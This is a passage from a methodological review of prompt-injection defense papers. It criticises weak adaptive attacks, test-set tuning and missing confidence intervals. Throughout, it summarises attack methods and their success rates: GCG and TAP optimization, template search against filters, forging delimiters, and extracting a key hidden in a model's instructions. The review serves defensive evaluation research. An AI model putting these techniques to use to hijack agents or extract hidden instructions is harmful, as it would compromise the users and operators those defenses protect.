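Three of the five teams attacked their own defense with a tailored or optimized attack, as did the Data Sentinel, Progent and DRIFT teams. So these teams commonly ran adaptive tests but omitted strong ones, as did the teams behind the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

StruQ's developers looked for delimiters similar to the ones that separate instructions from data, to see whether an attacker could slip them past the filter. These attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. But they tested only one part of the defense, and two existing optimized attacks did far better:

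| Attack | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike delimiters | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 9% | 36% |
| GCG | 58% | 56% |

The StruQ paper includes the TAP and GCG results in its main table and states that StruQ is not completely secure in the worst case. StruQ would have looked much more secure if the paper had reported only the attack tailored to it.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with AgentVigil, an automated attack that generates templates and keeps those that succeed most often. They ran it once against undefended agents and once against agents with PromptArmor, then tried the five best templates from each run. Both the agent and the filter used GPT-4.1.

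| Templates optimized against | ASR with no defense | Injected outputs PromptArmor missed | ASR with PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agents | 70.5% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Agents with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

Shi and colleagues describe PromptArmor as robust against strong adaptive attacks. However, the templates optimized against PromptArmor evaded it less often than the other templates did, and were also much worse at hijacking an undefended agent. The search for optimized templates probably failed, as in some of Google's tests on Gemini, perhaps because a defense that blocks nearly every attempt provides little feedback for improving them. The paper does not report how many attempts the search made.

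In PIArena's later test, an adaptive attack succeeded 92% of the time against PromptArmor. However, most of PIArena's tests used a much smaller model than GPT-4.1, and Shi and colleagues had already found that small models make poor filters. PIArena may therefore have tested a weaker version of the defense than they did.

Chen and colleagues describe their optimized attack in more detail than the other teams. The attack, GCG, used the model's weights and ran for up to 500 steps per sample, with 512 candidate texts at each step, for a maximum of 256,000 candidates per sample. It succeeded on 47.1% of samples against the 70B model with the defense and 98.1% without it. They also disclose that they ran the search only once per sample. But the attacker's goal was again to print a fixed word, and they ran no optimized attack on agent tasks, where Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate.

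Hines and colleagues thought carefully about adaptive attackers without testing any. They assume that the attacker has read the whole system prompt, explain how such an attacker could forge a fixed delimiter, and advise against delimiters for that reason. For marks placed throughout the text, they suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is

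1/*N*ᵏ.

An attacker has about a one in 24 million chance of guessing a marker made of five characters from a set of 30. This calculation covers only attackers who need to forge the marker. If the model sometimes follows instructions in text that is correctly marked as outside data, the attacker doesn't need to guess the marker, and only an experiment can show how often that happens.

### Choosing settings on the test data

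Li and Liu wanted a filter that would not flag harmless text for containing words such as "ignore". They found words that their first model wrongly treated as attacks, had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences with those words, and trained the filter again. To decide how many sentences to add, they compared three amounts on the same benchmarks they used for the final results:

| Sentences generated | Accuracy on harmless text with trigger words | Accuracy on other harmless text | Accuracy on attacks | Average |
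|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.6% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 86.0% | 71.1% | 83.2% |

They picked 1,000 because it had the highest average. The resulting bias is probably small, since there were only three options and two scored almost the same, but a separate development set would have removed it.

A larger problem with the test of harmless text with trigger words is that Li and Liu also built it themselves, using the same prompt that produced the extra training sentences. The prompt had GPT-4o-mini write sentences around chosen words. The test sentences were kept out of the training data, but they were generated the same way. The extra training raised accuracy on this test by 23 points, from 64.3% to 87.3%. On difficult harmless examples from PINT, another company's benchmark, it raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, from 87.9%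 to 91.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because PINT's examples left less room for improvement and don't center on trigger words, but the smaller gain is a better guide to how much the training helps on unfamiliar text.

Li and Liu also report that InjecGuard beat the best open competitor, ProtectAI v2, by 30.8%. That is a relative figure, and the difference in average accuracy is about 20 percentage points. Their score for catching attacks averages two benchmarks:

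| Filter | Attacks caught in PINT | Attacks caught in BIPIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 86.4% | 68.3% | 77.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 88.5% | 8.7% | 48.6% |

InjecGuard's lead in catching attacks comes entirely from BIPIA, and Li and Liu trained InjecGuard on BIPIA's training half. The lead may reflect a real ability to find injections inside documents, but it may also reflect that training, since ProtectAI v2 may not have been trained on similar data. PINT could instead put InjecGuard at a disadvantage, because it comes from Lakera, which sells a competing filter.

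A defense that needs no training can still be fitted to a test through the wording of its prompt. Shi and colleagues found that PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of injected tool outputs. When they added a definition of prompt injection to the prompt, it missed 15.7%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 11.2%. They tested both versions on AgentDojo, the benchmark they used for their main results, and do not mention using separate cases to develop the prompt. Newer models did equally well with different prompts, so any such fitting probably had little effect on the main results.

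Shi and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorized AgentDojo by giving it the beginning of each sample and comparing its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to count as memorized. The other teams could copy this useful check, though a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Hines and colleagues handled this risk better than anyone else in the sample. Adding a few examples of injections to the prompt cut the attack success rate with GPT-3.5 to below 5%, but they declined to rely on the result. They said some overlap between the examples and the test attacks was hard to avoid because both came from the same limited knowledge of how people attack models.

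### Usefulness and small samples

All five teams measured some cost of their defense, but two of the papers leave important gaps. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding outside text, for example in base64, as their strongest method, but only for highly capable models such as GPT-4. Their attack results for encoding are from GPT-3.5, where the attack success rate was 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for question answering. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 was mostly unaffected, so the low attack success rate and the preserved usefulness come from different models. The attacks may have failed on GPT-3.5 because it struggled to decode the text that contained them.

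PromptArmor reports utility under attack but not clean utility, meaning utility when there is no attack. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, the defense flagged only 0.6% of harmless tool outputs, so the loss in clean utility is probably small.

Chen and colleagues' results show why sample sizes matter. They report that their defense lowered utility by at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight benchmarks. The largest drop was a difference of one task on WASP, a web-browsing test with 37 harmless tasks, where the defended model completed 22 and the undefended model 23.

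On the same benchmark, attacks fully succeeded in 2 of 84 cases without the defense and in none with it. The upper end of a 95% interval for zero successes in 84 cases is

1 − 0.025^(1/84) ≈ 4.3%,

which is above the 2.4% for the undefended model. The WASP result therefore says almost nothing about whether the defense helped. The intervals treat every case as independent, which makes them too narrow on some benchmarks, but most developers could add them in an afternoon.

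Chen and colleagues also disclose that their main AgentDojo tests used sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each tool output, for both the defended and undefended models. The 1.9% ASR is therefore the combined result of the training and sandwiching. They also report results without sandwiching, which they say support the same conclusion.

### Which omissions matter most

Weak attacks inflate results the most. A stronger search raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96% and against PIGuard from 0% to 71%. Testing on too few goals or too simple a benchmark inflates results almost as much. Such testing missed a loss of more than 50 points in SecAlign's usefulness and a rise of more than 40 points in Data Sentinel's false negative rate, both of which appeared without any adaptive attack.

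Overlap between training and test data seems to matter less when they share only attack text, as Liu found with PIGuard. It can matter much more when they share a format or generator, as the 23-point gain on Li and Liu's own test suggests. Omitting confidence intervals doesn't bias results, but it lets developers present a difference of one or two cases as a finding.

The 2026 papers are somewhat more candid. In their revision, Chen et al. correct how earlier versions counted successes on one benchmark and state that strong adaptive attacks still succeed. ROPE's developers analyzed its failures and ran AutoDojo's adaptive search, which others could repeat. He et al. kept whole attack families out of training and reported a case where training on more attacks backfired. But three papers can't establish a trend, and StruQ's developers already reported its failures in 2024.

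### How common such problems are

The best evidence on how common these problems are comes from a review of the wider research on language models and security. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers published at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half concern the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls, with two people independently checking each one.

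Every paper had at least one pitfall. Of all the pitfalls that the reviewers judged to be at least likely, the papers discussed only 15.7%. Some of the nine bear directly on tests of defenses:

| Pitfall | Papers affected, including partial and likely cases |
|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 of 72 |
| Training data may overlap with test data | 47 of 72 |
| Conclusions extended to models that nobody tested | 34 of 72 |
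| One fixed or inadequate prompt for every model | 23 of 72 |
| Model may rely on features unrelated to the task | 22 of 72 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, but failing to identify the exact model was enough by itself to count 62 of them. None of those 62 papers discussed the problem, which matters for security. Evertz and colleagues hid a key in a model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 types of attack. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released under the same general name, leaked the key in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. One copy of the open model CodeLlama 7B leaked it in 19% of attempts at full precision, and in 58–70% when its weights were stored less precisely to save memory.

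Hines and colleagues give the month of each GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 version they used. Shi and colleagues name PromptArmor's models without version dates, so a later researcher who gets a different result can't be sure they tested the same system.

The count for overlapping data is less certain. In 27 of the 47 papers, the reviewers judged overlap likely without direct evidence, typically because the test data was public before the model's training ended. The total is also inconsistent, given as 65% of papers in one place and 57% in another. Evertz and colleagues tested one suspected overlap by giving seven models the first half of each of 100 messages that programmers had attached to code changes in well-known public projects. No model could complete any of them, so some of the likely cases may not involve overlap.

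To measure how much overlap between training and test data can raise a score, researchers trained a small model to detect software flaws, using three datasets, then retrained it with part of the test set added to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion as they added more. The model learned from labeled examples, much as a prompt-injection filter does, but the experiment didn't measure the effect on such filters. The result has less bearing on defenses that involve no training.

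The review's nine pitfalls don't include missing or weak adaptive attacks, so it doesn't show how common the most damaging omission is. Readers also can't separate out the results for prompt-injection defenses, because Evertz and colleagues deliberately don't attribute pitfalls to individual papers.

### Why developers leave things out

Computing demands are the best-supported reason for these omissions. StruQ estimates that TAP and GCG took more than 100 times as much computing time as its other attacks. In its tests, GCG couldn't run on BIPIA's cases because the documents were too long for the memory of one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Chen and colleagues also say that limited computing power kept them from testing more settings.

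But limited resources are a weaker excuse for leaving out black-box attacks. TAP needed only about 100 queries per sample in StruQ's tests, and AutoDojo also works on a small budget. A developer with a limited budget could run a good black-box search on a random subset of cases and report the confidence interval.

Shi and colleagues excluded white-box attacks because most agents run on models whose weights are private. That is reasonable for the versions of PromptArmor that use OpenAI's models, but they also tested it with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and reported nearly perfect detection. Their reason doesn't apply to that version, because an attacker could download the model and study the filter in private.

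In early 2024, developers also had no standard strong attack to run. StruQ's developers had to adapt the jailbreaking attacks TAP and GCG, and say they were the first to test a prompt-injection defense against them. Researchers can now reuse AutoDojo and PIArena, so this reason is much weaker. A standard attack is still only a sanity check, though.

Some gaps are outside the defense developers' control. Companies rarely disclose their models' training data, so outsiders can't rule out overlap with a public benchmark. Evertz and colleagues accept that researchers can't always avoid this problem, and ask them to discuss it openly.

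### Published advice

Most of Evertz and colleagues' advice takes little effort to follow. They ask researchers to report each model's exact version, the date they used it, the prompts, the settings and the precision of the weights. If a language model judges the results, they recommend checking a large enough sample by hand. They also advise researchers to limit their conclusions to the models they tested.

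Evertz and colleagues recommend using test data created after the model's training ended, to reduce the risk of overlap. If the data spans that date, a large drop in scores on the newer cases suggests that the model had seen the older ones. If all the data is older, researchers can test for memorization, as Shi and colleagues did. They can also check whether a model relies on irrelevant features by changing those features and seeing whether its answers change.

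A developer could follow all of this advice and still test only against AgentDojo's templates, so it needs to be combined with advice on attacks. Carlini and colleagues' checks for a weak attack would have flagged PromptArmor's adaptive test, and Jia and colleagues' advice to vary the tasks would have helped with the keyword tests. Nasr and colleagues' advice to attack one's own defense by hand applies to every defense in the sample. Like Carlini and colleagues, Evertz and colleagues warn against treating their recommendations as a fixed checklist.
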